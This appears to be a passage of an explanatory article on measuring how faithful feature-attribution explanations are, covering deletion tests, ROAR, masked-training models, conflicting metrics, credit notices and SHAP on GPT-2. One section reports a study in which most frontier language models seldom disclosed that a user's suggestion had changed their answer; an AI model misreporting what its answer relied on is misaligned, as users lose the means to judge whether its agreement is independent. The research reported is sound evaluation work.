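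Infidelity grades the amounts as well as the order. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* defines it, the tester draws random changes I to the input and computes

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, φ·I is the drop that they predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Low is good. Suppose each change deletes one of the three words. The actual drops are 0.2 for "good", 0 for "nice" and 0.2 for "very". The Shapley values predict 0.417, 0.367 and 0.117, so their infidelity is

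(0.217² + 0.367² + 0.083²) / 3 ≈ 0.063

An explainer that simply reports the effect of deleting each word would get a perfect 0.

### Damaged inputs and the choice of replacement

All five measures depend on how the model reacts to altered inputs. A review with missing words, or a photograph with grey holes, may be unlike anything in the training data. The score may drop because the model relied on the removed feature, or because the altered input is unfamiliar.

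Some results in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) suggest that damage to the image affects deletion scores. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 explainers on three image datasets, replacing pixels with the average colour of the training images. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, had a deletion score of 0.158, much better than the 0.264 of integrated gradients with a black baseline. Yet deconvolution's maps were almost identical whichever class it was explaining (similarity 0.9999), so they can hardly show why the network preferred one class to another. Deconvolution also had the worst insertion score, 0.117.

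The comparison is rough because deconvolution was run on only one of the two networks. Still, Kavak and Wachinger describe such maps as tracing edges and outlines, and an image is hard to recognise without its edges. This may be why deconvolution did well here, and why guided backpropagation did well in the occlusion test of Binder and colleagues.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the deleted input, as Sarpong and Commey note for Shapley values. In the suppressor model x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 4, so the comprehensiveness of x₂ is −3. If we instead average the output over the values of x₂ that are compatible with x₁ = 4, we get about 0.42, so the comprehensiveness is about 0.58.

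A mismatch between the explainer's baseline and the tester's replacement pixels may also distort comparisons. When Kavak and Wachinger gave integrated gradients a baseline of random noise instead of black, its deletion score improved from 0.264 to 0.127. They argue that a black baseline is a poor choice because it gives dark pixels no credit. That is a real weakness, but their test replaces deleted pixels with the average colour, so deleting a black pixel changes the image even though that pixel is identical to the black baseline. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably much closer to the average colour than black is. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using a baseline closer to the replacement colour. Repeating the test with black replacement pixels would show how much.

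### Explainers graded by their own procedure

LIME, Shapley methods and occlusion all work by removing features and measuring how the output changes. A deletion test therefore evaluates them on something close to what they have already measured.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. AttriCoT removes one reasoning step at a time and records how the log-probability of each later step changes. A linear model turns these changes into scores. To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the top-ranked steps, up to 20% of those available, and measured the drop in the same log-probability.

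On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored between 139 and 231 across the four reasoning models, measured by the area under the curve of these drops (higher is better). The best version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method, scored between 123 and 196. Rankings from a much larger language model, prompted with one example, scored between 62 and 143. But AttriCoT measures the same quantity as the test, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

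The outcome wasn't guaranteed, since the effects of removing single steps don't determine the effect of removing several together. On logic puzzles, Thought Anchors did as well as AttriCoT for one of the models. The result is good evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effect of removing steps from a finished chain of reasoning, but weaker evidence that it would win a test based on another principle.

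Some developers optimise the explainer for the test. According to Kavak and Wachinger, the image explainer DiffIG uses guidance trained on the same combination of insertion and deletion scores that its developers use to evaluate it. A good score on that measure is then weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Retraining the model on the damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

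1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explainer.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with such gaps, so they are not unusual inputs for it. If its accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels contained information that the remaining ones did not. Hooker and colleagues found that the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only certain methods that combine many noisy maps of the same image did clearly better than random choice.

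The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explainer ranks the first feature highest and the second lowest. When the first feature is removed, the retrained network uses the second and is just as accurate, so the explainer gets the worst possible score, even though deleting the first feature from the original model's input would have ruined its predictions. ROAR therefore measures whether the top-ranked features contain information available nowhere else, which depends more on the data than on the target model.

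*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. So even a retrained network that matched the original's accuracy might rely on different features.

A retrained network can also use the pattern of removed pixels as a code for the class, like the code L2X learned on handwritten digits. If the removed pixels always form the shape of the digit, the new network can recognize the digit from the gap. Accuracy then stays high even though the explainer found the right pixels.

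### Training for the test in advance

Madsen and colleagues move the training to the beginning. They define an attribution as faithful, for a given set of changes to the model's input or internal features, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts the effect of each change to within a set tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model has trained on inputs with such changes, or its developers have explicitly adapted it to them.

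By this standard, SHAP and occlusion usually fail on an ordinary model because it was not trained on the zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks these methods use. Gradients can fail the first condition because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while the user wants to know the effect of removing a word.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by filling in gaps. During training, a share t of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, turns into a mask token, and the model has to reconstruct the originals. To score token i, Madsen and colleagues replace it with the mask and subtract:

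αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the output token. Nobody has to retrain anything afterwards, and the model under test is the one that people use, so the objection to ROAR doesn't apply. The requirement also seems affordable. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

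Training with masks deals with unfamiliar inputs, but leaves the other problems. For single tokens, agreement is automatic because αᵢ is defined as the effect of masking token i, so the condition is only a real test when several tokens are masked together. A model that has learned to fill gaps also treats a mask as an unknown word to predict. In "The movie was very [gap], I loved it", it will probably predict a word of praise, so the score for "good" could be small even if the model used that word. The training therefore defines "absent" in a way that may not suit every user. It also doesn't help explain an existing model that was never trained on masks.

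### What to do when the measures disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a paper from November 2026, proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. The proof is one example with four features that are each present or absent. The model's score is 20 with all four present. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

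| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution exactly matches the results of removing features one at a time, but its top two features do worst on both other measures. On their own, those two score only 1, while features 3 and 4 together score 6. The model isn't especially odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

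The last two columns conflict because the comprehensiveness of a set is, by definition, the sufficiency score of everything outside it. Optimising comprehensiveness favours a set whose remainder is useless, while optimising sufficiency favours a set that works alone. These can be different sets if some features are redundant.

The paper doesn't measure how often such reversals happen with trained networks. It argues that more accurate measurement wouldn't resolve them, because an explanation is faithful only if its claim about the model is true, and a list of scores alone doesn't specify the claim. The same list could mean that the prediction needed these features or that these features were enough for it. The paper therefore recommends choosing and justifying a measure based on the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose.

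One example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, relative to an applicant who was approved. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, correcting it would have lowered the score by 4, but the applicant has no reason to check it because the notice doesn't mention credit use.

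Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The paper concludes that the law and its purposes favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but don't settle how to treat joint effects. Even in a setting with detailed rules, its advice therefore doesn't always identify a single measure.

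### Checking which sources a language model relied on

People now often ask a language model what its answer is based on. The parts of the input that the model names are a kind of feature attribution, which researchers can check by removing those parts. In October 2026, *Did the Model Use That?* by Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven frontier models this way.

Zhou and colleagues used 1,708 questions, some about trivia and some about common misconceptions, and added a user's suggested answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential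 if the model had given another answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They left out the remaining cases, in which the model had given the suggested answer and gave it again in exactly two reruns.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of other suggestions that it didn't credit. A model that always or never credits the user gets 0.50.

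| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B (small open model) | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 had the best result of the eleven models. Outputs from most of the others rarely mentioned that a user's suggestion had changed the answer, and GPT-5 mini's outputs credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had.

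This version of the removal test avoids damaged inputs. A question without a suggestion is an ordinary question, so the reruns show how the model normally behaves.

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own responses after correcting the final line of each to match the measured influence. Training it instead to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning didn't improve its final answers. On a smaller set of 105 questions, that version's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50.

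The 0.79 should be compared with the score of a simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion. This rule uses no information from inside the model, but it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A fairer comparison uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule always scores 0.50. On these answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.52 to 0.74, so the model had learned something about its own dependence on the user.

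The skill didn't transfer automatically. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score for reporting its use of search results from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84.

Redundancy limits what the reruns can show, as it did for the word "nice" in the film review. If the model copies a suggestion but would have found the same answer without it, the suggestion counts as not influential. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say that they measure dependence, not internal reliance. Dependence is the right thing to measure for a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement is independent support, but it may not be for someone studying how the model reached its answer.

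### Steering internal features

Researchers can also apply an explainer to features inside a language model and test the explainer by changing those features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) does this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

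Researchers trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from features inside GPT-2, and used SHAP to score the features. They then raised each of 116 features in turn at the last token and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

The size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. The correlations for direction (whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural network. Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effects of steering.

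These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the steering changed GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to learn about the language model. But a classifier may use features that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word. The Shapley values for the linear classifier were exact, so errors in computing them can't explain any mismatch there.

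The near-zero correlation for direction also has a more mundane explanation. With a linear classifier, the score of feature j, averaged over sentences, is

wⱼ × (average activation in the explained sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the classifier's weight. Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is largely an accident of sampling. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. In a separate test that switched active features off, their correlation with the direction of the effect was positive but weak, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

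Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested two kinds of edit on 100 sentences each, adding a clause that expressed sentiment and deleting the only sentiment word. They scored how well the explainers ranked the features whose activation had changed above the others, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though 77% of the deletions moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature is easy to find.
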